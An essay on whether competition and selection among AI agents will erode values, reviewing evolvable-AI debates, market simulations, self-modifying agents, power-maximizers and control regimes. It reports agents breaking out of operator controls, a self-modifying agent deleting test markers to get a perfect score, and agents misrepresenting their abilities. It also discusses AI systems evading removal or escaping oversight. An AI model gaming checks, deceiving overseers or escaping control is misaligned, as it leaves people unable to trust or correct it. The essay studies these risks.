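In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish two regimes. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. One of their examples of the second is Tierra, a closed digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, as Boudry describes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

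The three scientists doubt that the comparison with farm animals applies to AI. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make the systems harder to control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, harm doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus has no intelligence and still evolved to manipulate its hosts.

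They also object that AI has many breeders. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking others.

Boudry replied in a *PNAS* letter, "Domesticated, not feral", and at greater length in his essay. He says that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes, which made dogs less likely to all end up alike. He adds that chess programs now play far better than any human but have not become harder to control.

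Neither reply fully answers the objection. A chess program's skill is useless away from the board, but a skill such as programming or persuasion can help a system get around its controls. Variety among breeders protects only the traits they disagree about. Nearly all of them want AI to be cheap, so a value that makes it expensive is at a disadvantage.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the evidence is complete. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged only by outward traits, and that too much caution also does harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power, for example, for tens of thousands of deaths from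 air pollution.

Boudry also denies that present AI systems have drives like those of evolved animals. A reader objected that AI agents now pursue goals for longer, and cited a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident is evidence that agents can get past their operators' controls, but not of natural selection, because a system can do this without descending from systems that survived by doing it.

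The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and neither claims it is already well under way. Müller and colleagues write that evolvable AI may be "just at the first steps". Both also expect that if AI systems ever reproduced freely, imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

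Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when a system has moved from one regime towards the other. They propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something makes the versions differ, such as rewriting or further training.
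- Rewards, sales or survival determine which versions continue.
- The system has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computers.

They would also have developers keep records of each system's ancestry. Such a checklist can show that selection is possible, but not how strong it is. To learn that, regulators would also have to measure how much a trait changes the number of copies a system leaves.

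### A market with 20 agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, observed selection among AI agents directly. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

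Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In another, errors carried no fine, but it paid one unit for every token it produced (the word fragments in which language models write). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was Claude's rewording of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither Claude nor the agents knew how the market worked, and the agents got no feedback, so they couldn't adopt a strategy to avoid bankruptcy.

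A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two random agents and replaced them with reworded copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Average over ten runs | Fines for errors | Charge for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
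| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Selection in both markets was extremely strong. In the market with fines, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round and used up its starting balance in about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens to break even, and the founders used about three times as many. Among 20 competitors, chance easily outweighs a 1% disadvantage, but not one that bankrupts an agent in about five rounds.

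The number of surviving lineages helps distinguish selection from random drift. In the neutral condition, where only chance eliminated lineages, about 7 of the 20 founding lineages survived. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate (1.99 per round, compared with 2), but only 1.3 lineages survived on average. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from one founder.

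This matters for traits unrelated to token use, because new agents inherited a whole prompt. Everything in a founder's prompt therefore spread or disappeared together, much as neighbouring genes do. If the only founder with instructions to be polite gave long answers, politeness would probably have died out, even if the polite wording itself used no tokens.

### Changes that nobody selected for

In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens but not for errors, accuracy collapsed. A language model does long multiplication much better if it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selection against token use also reduced accuracy, as happens with genetically correlated traits in animals. By the final rounds, prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the market with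 fines told agents to double-check their calculations.

In the terms of the *PNAS* debate, this was a breeder scenario, since humans set the payments and controlled all the copying, but it produced agents that few customers would want. The experiment therefore supports the worry that breeders can get traits they didn't intend. It doesn't show that AI systems are about to escape from their breeders.

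Some changes may have happened without selection. In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market with fines. This rise could be due to chance, since there were only ten runs, or Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewords them. The comparison is rough because the neutral condition replaced agents more than twice as often, which gave any such tendency more chances to have an effect. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the high final accuracy in the market with fines partly to selection, since it was significantly higher than in the neutral condition. They don't draw the same conclusion about the higher token use in that market.

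Real AI models also change in consistent directions as people modify them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models from the same family resembled each other, so they inherit traits, but modified versions tended to drop support for languages other than English. Like copying errors, such one-directional changes can make a trait rarer without any selection. They could become more important if AI systems design their own successors, as Harris (2026) assumes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

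### From arithmetic to values

Accuracy at multiplication is a skill, not a value. The underlying model also stayed the same, so selection could change only the instructions it received. Selection among models with different training might have different effects.

The payments were also unrealistic, since few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some kinds of work nobody can check the answers or bothers to, and that most real AI systems face a charge or limit on tokens. If so, a habit such as explaining the risks of a plan could disappear because it makes answers longer, even though nobody objects to it.

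A lower charge would have left far more slack. At 0.2 units per token, an agent that used 443 tokens would have paid about 89 units and kept 11. If every agent had made a profit, none would have gone bankrupt, and the accurate ones would not have been replaced. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one charge, so they didn't find the charge at which accuracy starts to disappear. To study values, researchers could give some agents an instruction that uses tokens without earning money, such as warning users about dangers, and measure how long it lasts at different charges.

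Pilgrim and colleagues also describe experiments that bear more directly on values. In one, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which they could donate to each other, and let the more successful half of each generation advise the next. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. The same kind of competition may therefore have opposite effects on different models, but the experiment had no neutral condition, so the changes may have come from how the models passed on advice rather than from selection.

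Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions, and the agents began to misrepresent their abilities. El and Zou trained models to win an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased. In both experiments, the agents changed through their own revisions or through training, not because deceptive agents replaced honest ones. Competition can therefore make agents less honest before selection has had time to act.

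### When users copy each other's assistants

People also choose which AI assistant to use and what to tell it, and they can copy these choices from each other. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who made and copied such choices. Each user had an assistant based on one of three models and told it to act either for the good of the group or for the user alone. The assistants played three games in which cooperation helped everyone but individuals could gain by not cooperating.

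After each round of games, every user compared results with one random peer. If both had done equally well, the user copied the peer's model and instruction with a probability of 50%. If the peer had done better by the largest possible margin, the probability was only 73%. Users also occasionally switched at random. The researchers ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times.

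| Game | Group size | Users with cooperative instructions | Welfare (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a shared benefit | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated in large groups even though users only mildly preferred to copy successful peers. Willis and colleagues think cooperation did better in small groups partly because some happened to contain only cooperative assistants, which earned a lot and attracted imitators.

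Cooperation also required a smaller sacrifice in small groups. In the first game, the computer doubled each player's contribution and divided it equally among the group. A player who contributed one unit got back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss was almost twice as large in the bigger group.

The choice of model also mattered. When all the assistants in this game ran on Gemini, the group did fairly well even if every user gave selfish instructions, because Gemini still cooperated fairly often. GPT cooperated less under selfish instructions, and when users could switch models, GPT with those instructions made up more than 65% of the large-group population, compared with 16% for Gemini with the same instructions.

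Willis and colleagues warn against treating these results as forecasts. Their assistants couldn't communicate or recognize each other, so none could build a reputation. The simulated users had no brand loyalty, could switch assistants easily and cared only about their payoffs. Real users may keep a considerate assistant even if a ruthless one would earn them more, because they would be ashamed to use it. The simulation leaves out that source of slack, so it can't show how much competition such users would tolerate before they switched.

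## Whether agents that redesign themselves would remove the slack

Natural selection leaves slack partly because it has no foresight. It can only favour variants that already exist, and it needs many generations to replace one with another. An AI system that understood its own code could plan a change, test it on thousands of copies of itself and install it on all of them the same day. It could also find out how much each of its values makes it less competitive. It might then give those values up or keep them, depending on its goals.

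### What planning and testing do to each source of slack

Evolution and markets put pressure on a weakness only when competitors exploit it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps paying to travel in circles. A self-improving system would look for all its flaws before competitors exploited them, and fix those that didn't take too many resources to fix.

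A developer who tests two versions side by side can detect a small disadvantage that selection might miss because of chance. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 40,000 trials of each version, 0.1 points takes 4 million, and 0.01 points takes 400 million. Few shops have that many customers, but a developer whose agents do a billion jobs a day can use those jobs as trials.

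Trials can also separate the effects of traits that selection acts on together. Suppose a developer switches 100 habits on or off in each copy, each independently and at random. If the habits don't affect each other much, one large trial measures each of them almost as precisely as a trial of that habit alone. A value that survives because it is linked to a useful trait would then lose that protection.

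Once a trial identifies a better version, every copy can have it overnight, whereas selection would need hundreds of generations. AI systems can also change without a new version, because they learn from examples within a conversation and developers can rewrite their instructions in seconds.

In nature, changing conditions protect a trait if they reverse the pressure on it before selection eliminates it. An agent that can switch between designs doesn't have to wait for selection to change it, just as people put on coats instead of growing fur. A firm that values giving could remove the slack without losing that value by stopping its donations in every bad year and resuming them in every good one.

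Planning also helps an agent cross fitness valleys. On the imaginary planet where an eye needs three parts that are useless separately, selection takes about 200,000 generations to produce one. An engineer who understands what an eye does can build all three parts at once. An engineer who doesn't has to search, and extra trials don't make up for much of the missing understanding, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. With 1,000 possible changes, there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four.

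Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI evolution to be fast for a similar reason. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that AI systems will inherit what earlier systems learned and improve by design, instead of waiting for useful random mutations. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes some ways this could happen. Developers can write what a model has learned back into the version they copy, merge two models, or add small modules that carry a new skill. An AI system could also borrow useful code from public libraries, much as bacteria pick up antibiotic resistance genes from each other.

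Foresight also makes bad luck less likely to eliminate a ruthless new practice, because an agent that understands why the practice should work can try it again after an unlucky failure.

Some slack would remain even if agents could redesign themselves. If two values lead to the same behaviour, no test can distinguish them, so neither testing nor selection can weed out an owner's plan to found a museum until he starts spending money on it. Planning also can't shorten the distances between galaxies, which would still limit competition. An agent with a large lead would still have time before its rivals caught up, although less if they could redesign themselves too.

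### A model of the speed-up

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much faster learning and self-directed search could be than selection. Each individual in their model bets on one of two states of the world, which we can think of as a wet or a dry year. Those who bet correctly have *m* offspring, and the rest have none. If a year is wet with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of a lineage bets on wet years, the lineage's expected growth rate is

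$$I = \ln m + p \ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always bet on the likelier kind of year would die out the first time the other kind came, so a lineage does best by splitting its bets in proportion to the probability of each kind.

Suppose the climate changes and the probability of a wet year rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already places 60% of its bets on wet years, while everyone else still places 40%. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. If the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on what they learn, recovery takes 22 generations. If they also try one modification of themselves per generation, which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, it takes about six. If they try ten modifications per generation and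 keep the best, it takes about four.

Selection also requires that some individuals already have the right behaviour. Each tenfold drop in their initial share adds about 28 generations to the time selection takes. If there are none, selection cannot spread the behaviour, but learners can still adapt.

These times follow from the learning and search rates that Lo and Zhao chose, so they don't measure how fast real AI systems adapt. If learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation, selection would be faster in the long run. The comparison also assumes that learning and search always move in the right direction.

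### The end states that people fear

If every agent used these abilities only to grow, the results could resemble Bostrom's two scenarios, one without conscious minds and one without leisure. In the first, uploads hire specialist modules to do their thinking. Modules that follow a common standard are more productive because they work with more partners, so competition pushes all modules towards the standard. Bostrom suspects that a human-like mind may be the best arrangement only for a brain made of neurons, which can't copy its parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains. He also considers whether modules might work well only in sets about as large as a human mind, because a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, but he sees no strong reason to count on this.

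Bostrom compares the large systems in such a society to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for human beings, but in this society nobody would be left to benefit. In the scenario without leisure, all the drudgery might improve only "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a crowded economy of uploads, which he calls "ems". They live in a few dense, hot cities, spend most of their time in virtual reality, and work nearly all day for wages close to subsistence. Employers copy whole teams at once. Most ems are temporary copies whose lives end after a short task, and most are subjectively at least 50 years old, the age at which they are most productive. Ordinary humans live comfortably at the margins of this economy.

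Hanson views this world more favorably than many of his readers do, and reminds them that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until a few centuries ago. A comment apparently by Hanson on Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) puts a typical em's income at 10% above subsistence. The review itself describes most ems as comfortable. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the scenario, put in plain English, "very bright".

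It is unclear whether ems would enjoy such lives. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against asking whether we would be happy if we worked constantly and never saw our families, because ems could be very different from us. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the same part of the book, lists reasons they might be happier, such as selection for people who like to work and the absence of injuries. The answer depends largely on whether happy workers work harder.

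Caplan's main objection, on Econlib (2016), is that employers would copy the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with little private life rather than typical people, so much of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would be wrong. This objection is strong because Hanson expects nearly all ems to descend from a tiny, carefully chosen group. Such ems could still be content, but they keep human feelings mainly because they are exact copies of humans. Agents that could redesign their minds would not have that reason to keep feelings that slowed them down.

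### Why an optimizer might protect its values

Suppose the owner who wants to found a museum could take a pill that made him want only growth. He might die richer, but he wouldn't found the museum, so taking the pill would be a bad choice by his present standards.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applied this reasoning to self-improving AI. An agent judges every change to itself by the goals it has now. If it changed its goals, its future self would work towards something else, so it normally has good reason to protect them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. It would resist a change that made it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

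The main reason to think that self-improving agents would keep values that selection acts against is that they don't regard spending on those values as waste. Selection acts against opera lovers if the money they spend on tickets leaves them with fewer successors. An agent that loves opera would remove its circular preferences and slow algorithms, but it would spend the savings on more opera.

The argument works only for some kinds of agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that common learning methods fail these conditions. Some systems have no model of the future and repeat whatever brought them reward.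 If such a system set its own reward to the maximum, it would learn to keep it there. Others evaluate an action as if they would behave perfectly afterwards, so they overlook that a modification could change how they behave.

An agent may also understand the danger and still make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future at the wrong rate. They find that self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually lead them away from their original goals.

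Even a small chance of error matters because the agent redesigns itself often. If each redesign has a 0.1% chance of altering its goals and it makes one a day, it has a 69% chance of keeping them for a year and a less than 3% chance of keeping them for ten. It could reduce the risk by checking each change more thoroughly or changing itself less often, but either would slow it down compared with a rival that didn't try to preserve its goals.

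### Trading goals for power

An agent can sometimes serve its goals by changing them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with one such case, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even at its own expense, and shows its new goals to its enemies so that they have a reason to leave it alone. Self-Aware Systems describes cases closer to surrender. A very poor system might accept payment to make promoting a company's products one of its goals, and a defeated system might agree to give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

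Competition makes such offers more common because it leaves more agents poor or defeated. Such an agent might keep most of its goals in the first deal and lose a little more in the next. After enough deals, it might have little left of its original goals, even though each deal was sensible at the time.

Even if almost every agent protects its goals perfectly, a single lineage that trades its other goals for faster growth can eventually outnumber the rest. Suppose one lineage in a million makes this trade and doubles every 10 days, while the others double every 11 days because they check each redesign carefully. If nothing else limits either group, the fast lineage makes up half the population after six years. Some agents may also want only power from the beginning, and so have nothing to trade away.

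This reply works only if changing one's goals brings an advantage that isn't available otherwise. An agent that wants to build a museum in a thousand years can reinvest as hard as any power-maximizer and needs only to check that it still wants the museum. As computers get faster, that check may take very little of their computing power. The fast lineage also needs room to grow, and it can't take over by copying itself if the others already own most resources and can defend them.

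Bostrom adds that intelligent agents can form alliances, unlike plants or bacteria competing for the same niche. Agents that care about more than growth might join the side that wins a war for resources. If agents could inspect each other's minds and control their own motives, they could commit themselves to an alliance permanently, so the winners couldn't abandon their less efficient partners. Bostrom stresses that this would be a dangerous and wasteful way to reach safety.

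He also notes that some agents might survive only by suppressing their other interests forever. Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, because an agent could still love music and never find a good time to listen to it.

### How far deliberate design reaches

AI systems are already very good at searching for answers that a computer can check. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In about 88 hours, they found a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations break down in finite time. They then spent 17 hours on a version that the proof checker Lean could verify.

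AI agents also search for ways to improve themselves. Lo and Zhao mention AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and evaluates the results. The Brighter Side of News reports that most such experiments still run in closed test environments under human oversight.

If the standard conjecture about computation is right, even a perfect designer can't quickly reach the top of the hardest fitness landscapes. But this only limits how much further the leaders can improve, and competitors with worse designs still lose ground to them.

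Agents that redesign themselves could use a program to check a proof, but they would have no quick way to check whether a value will benefit them over the next 20 years. They would have to wait for the outcome or rely on a substitute measure, which may be wrong. Slack will therefore probably disappear first where success is easy to measure.

More attempts don't always help much, even where success is easy to measure. In Lo and Zhao's model, if a single attempt can close at most half of the gap, unlimited attempts per generation would be less than twice as fast as one. Each attempt also takes computing power. By their formula, an agent with the learning rate in the climate example should make three attempts per generation if each takes a tenth as much computing power as the learning step, and only one if it takes half as much. The agent should make fewer attempts on harder problems, because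 each one achieves less.

An inefficiency can survive if finding it would cost more than removing it would save. Suppose a search costs $1 million and would save one cent per copy of an agent per year. The search isn't worthwhile for an agent with 1,000 copies, which would save $10 a year, but it is for one with a billion copies, which would save $10 million a year. This source of slack therefore shrinks as an agent's copies multiply.

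### Wrong targets and adapting rivals

A self-improving agent needs some measure of success, and the measure may be wrong. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents modify their own code. Researchers tested whether its agents falsely reported using a tool. One descendant agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the test used to detect such reports.

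In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent with the wrong target moves to it and stays there, and more search only gets it there sooner. Suppose the best share of bets on wet years is 60%, but the agents' own test leads them to bet 58%. Individuals who bet 60% have an advantage over the rest of only about 0.08% per generation. If they start at one in 10,000, they need around 11,000 generations to become half the population. If the test led agents to bet 50%, the advantage would be 2%, and they would need about 460 generations. Selection therefore corrects large errors fairly quickly but takes much longer to correct small ones.

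A poor measure of performance can protect a value if it leaves out the ways that value makes an agent less competitive, but it can also remove a value that helps the agent compete. For example, a company that judges its AI assistants by how many customers they deal with per hour may train them to be impatient and lose those customers a few years later. Selection among companies might have preserved patience, but it acts more slowly than the optimization within one company that removes it.

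Rivals also change, so a design that wins in current tests may lose later. Millidge asks why one super-plankton hasn't replaced all the others, although plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Part of his answer is that when one type becomes common, other species gain by specializing against it, which reduces its advantage. This allows many designs to survive, but it doesn't give any of them much slack.

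In 2020, Wang and Wellman found a similar contest in simulated financial markets. Traders can "spoof" a market by placing orders they don't intend to fill, to mislead others about demand. As the researchers improved their detection software, an adaptive spoofer could still evade it, but its spoofing became less effective. Both sides can use up resources in such a contest without either getting far ahead.

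Adaptation can also weaken competition. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adopting them raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, probably because the algorithms learned not to undercut each other. The stations' owners gained slack at their customers' expense and could spend the extra profit as they liked.

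## Limits on competition that are set and enforced on purpose

Competitors can sometimes create slack by following a common rule. A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays may lose customers to a rival who stays open. If the law closes every shop on Sundays, all the shopkeepers get a day off without losing customers to each other. But each could then make extra money by secretly opening, so the rule needs enforcement.

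### When cheating doesn't pay

People who weigh up the consequences will obey a rule if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating:

$$qF > g$$

Here *q* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty, including anything the cheat has to give back, and *g* is the gain. If cheating gains 5 and enforcers catch one cheat in five, the penalty must be above 25. If they catch only one in a hundred, it must be above 500. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968.

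A larger penalty can't always make up for poor detection. A firm that owns only 10 can't pay a fine of 25, so enforcers would have to catch more than half of such cheats. The penalty also has to come in time, because a group that cheats its way into control of the government won't pay it.

The condition also applies to competitors that don't calculate, such as bacteria, because cheats that do worse on average become rarer. But selection favours the cheats that are hardest to catch. With a gain of 5, a penalty of 30 and a 20% chance of detection, the average cheat loses 1. A type of cheat that is caught only 10% of the time makes a net gain of 2, and it will spread until enforcers get better at catching it.

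### Fair genes, policing bees and tumours

In many biological cases, a larger unit suppresses competition among its parts. In most animals, each parent has two versions of a gene and passes each to about half of its offspring. A variant that reached more than half could spread even if it harmed its carriers. In fruit flies, one group of variants reaches 95% or more of a male carrier's offspring because sperm without the variant fail to develop. If fathers pass a rare variant to 95% of their offspring and mothers pass it to the usual 50%, it can spread even if it lowers its carriers' fitness by 30%.

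In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh explained why such cheats are uncommon. Nearly all the animal's other genes are harmed by the cheat without sharing its advantage, so selection favours mutations in them that stop it. He compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority can act against a selfish member. This works well, and when Sara Carioscia and colleagues analysed 41,189 human sperm from 25 men in 2022, they found no convincing sign that any gene reached more than its fair share of sperm. But a few cheats persist in other species, including one in house mice that is often passed to over 90% of a male carrier's offspring.

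Honeybees suppress competition over who lays eggs. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares half of her genes with her own son and a quarter with a son of the queen. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker shares only about 15% with another worker's son. Each worker's genes therefore spread most if she lays eggs herself and destroys other workers' eggs.

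In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put male eggs from both workers and queens into hives. Within a day, the bees had removed almost all the workers' eggs but only about half of the queens'. Workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a typical colony, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. A later comparison of ten species of wasps and bees found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs where this policing, the removal of workers' eggs, was more effective.

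In 1995, the biologist Steven Frank published a model of when such policing evolves. Each member's share of the group's output is proportional to how hard it competes, but the output shrinks as members compete harder. Without policing, members put a fraction 1 − *r* of their effort into competing, where *r* is their relatedness. Half-siblings, with an *r* of 0.25, therefore waste three-quarters of what they could have produced. Policing evolves if a member would give up less than a fraction 1 − *r* of its own success by policing as hard as possible. Strangers gain the most from policing because close relatives restrain themselves without much of it.

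The cells of a body are almost genetically identical, but mutations can turn one of them into a competitor. *Studies On Slack* describes several defences against this. Damaged cells destroy themselves, the immune system kills others, and most cell lines can divide only a limited number of times. When researchers disabled one important tumour-suppressing gene in mice, about three-quarters of the animals had tumours within six months.

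A cancer that gets past these defences usually dies with its host. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, where tumour cells spread from one animal to another and have evolved as independent lineages that survive the death of any one host.

### Rules that a higher level imposes

Alexander uses cancer suppression as a model for human institutions. Competition between bodies or firms can favour those that restrain competition among their own cells or employees, provided they have common rules and a way to punish members who break them. Foxes have no such rules or punishments, so a fox that has fewer cubs to keep the rabbits from running out leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours.

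Such rules can provide slack. A researcher whose job is up for review every year has to keep publishing minor papers, even if a ten-year project would be worth more. Tenure removes that pressure, which helps researchers cross a fitness valley. If it leads to better research, universities that offer it should do better than those that don't. Alexander also cites the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which gives more influence to investors who commit to keeping their shares for a long time.

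Patents and overtime laws also limit competition on purpose. A patent typically bars imitators for 20 years, so the inventor can charge more than the cost of production. Since 1938, American law has required employers to pay many workers at least 50% extra for hours beyond a weekly limit, now 40. Because rivals pay more to keep their staff late, an employer who wants to send staff home in the evening loses less by doing so.

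These institutions spread through campaigns and legislation, not because groups without them died out. Many universities were centuries old before they adopted tenure. American professors won it through their association, which campaigned for it from 1915 and agreed on common principles with the colleges in 1940. Unions and reformers fought for shorter working hours, and governments created patents by law. Competition among groups may help explain why some of these rules last, but not how they began.

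The objection is correct about the history, and it weakens Alexander's suggestion that competition among groups will tend to produce good rules. He expected this only where politics and resistance to change don't get in the way. The objection doesn't affect the claim that a rule with a penalty can create slack, whoever wrote the rule. But even a good rule doesn't determine how people use that slack. A commenter on *Studies On Slack* points out that a selfish professor with tenure might spend the time playing video games.

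Selection among groups can also produce restraint in unpleasant ways. In 1976, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly used the groups of flour beetles with the fewest adults to start the next generation of groups. Some groups became more cannibalistic, while others laid fewer eggs or took longer to mature. Wade selected for small groups but had no control over how they stayed small. Alexander writes that the beetles became cannibals instead of having smaller families, which is only partly right.

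### One authority over everyone

A rule that limits competition can't protect anyone from competitors beyond its reach, so Bostrom considered a singleton, a single decision-maker or binding order at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful AI, a lasting alliance of great powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere held and enforced.

A singleton could change which behaviour is rewarded without running everyone's life. For example, it could tax returns at 10% and exempt agents that spend that much on welfare. Those agents would then grow as fast as agents that reinvest everything left after the tax. The singleton would have to introduce the tax before the agents that reinvest everything became powerful enough to refuse to pay.

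Competition would continue inside the singleton, including among its enforcers. Some tree wasp workers that destroy other workers' eggs also lay their own. Inspectors could similarly shut down other people's forbidden projects while protecting their friends', and use the advantage to win promotion. Carlsmith notes that selection can act at many levels at once, so an authority that wanted to stop it might have to watch its departments, its officials and the software they use. The singleton would also have no rival to reveal its mistakes, which is part of why Hanson worries about a single world culture.

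Even a singleton that controls a whole planet may have competitors elsewhere. At a talk, Carlsmith was asked what would happen if a civilization that had restrained competition met aliens that hadn't. He answered that the restrained civilization would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody else within reach.

### The dilemma of control

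Enforcement is hardest against power-maximizing agents, because they have no reason to help an agreement work. An authority would have to stop anyone from creating such agents, or keep them too weak to matter. Carlsmith thinks this could require limits on reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He compares this kind of control to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

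An authority strong enough to enforce limits on competition could become a tyranny, and reliable copying of its values could make the tyranny last. Carlsmith also worries about milder failures. The authority might be incompetent or behave like a guild that keeps newcomers out, and people would stop experimenting and learning. People who support strong control usually imagine the best version of it, but they may get a worse one.

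Another reason for caution is that a group can suppress competition without benefiting its members. According to Rainey, in every known case where separate organisms became a new individual, those organisms lost autonomy. For example, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies its energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. He describes how something similar could happen to people if firms stored their routines in AI systems that they could copy into new firms. Competition among those firms could then favour staff who followed the AI's decisions. This scenario is speculative, but nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that humans would be the part in control, even though they built the AI.

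A narrower rule would be less dangerous but hard to enforce. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every set of values except those that aim only at growth, and Carlsmith agreed that the problem shrinks if an authority has to prevent only a few kinds of values. But inspectors who saw only behaviour couldn't tell a power-maximizer from an agent that planned to build museums once the contest was over, so they would be unlikely to detect violations, however large the penalty. They would have to examine the agents' minds, which requires far more intrusive powers than the rule's narrow wording suggests.

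Carlsmith concludes that, despite the risks, the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where power-maximizers are concerned. He is less certain how bad a world without such control would be, since any agent intelligent enough to build spaceships might be conscious and the world might be varied. His conclusion is reasonable if the controls are strong enough to work and people can still remove those who run them, but nobody has shown how to guarantee both.

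### Attempts to slow the AI race

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July and signed by people inside the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories explain that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171.

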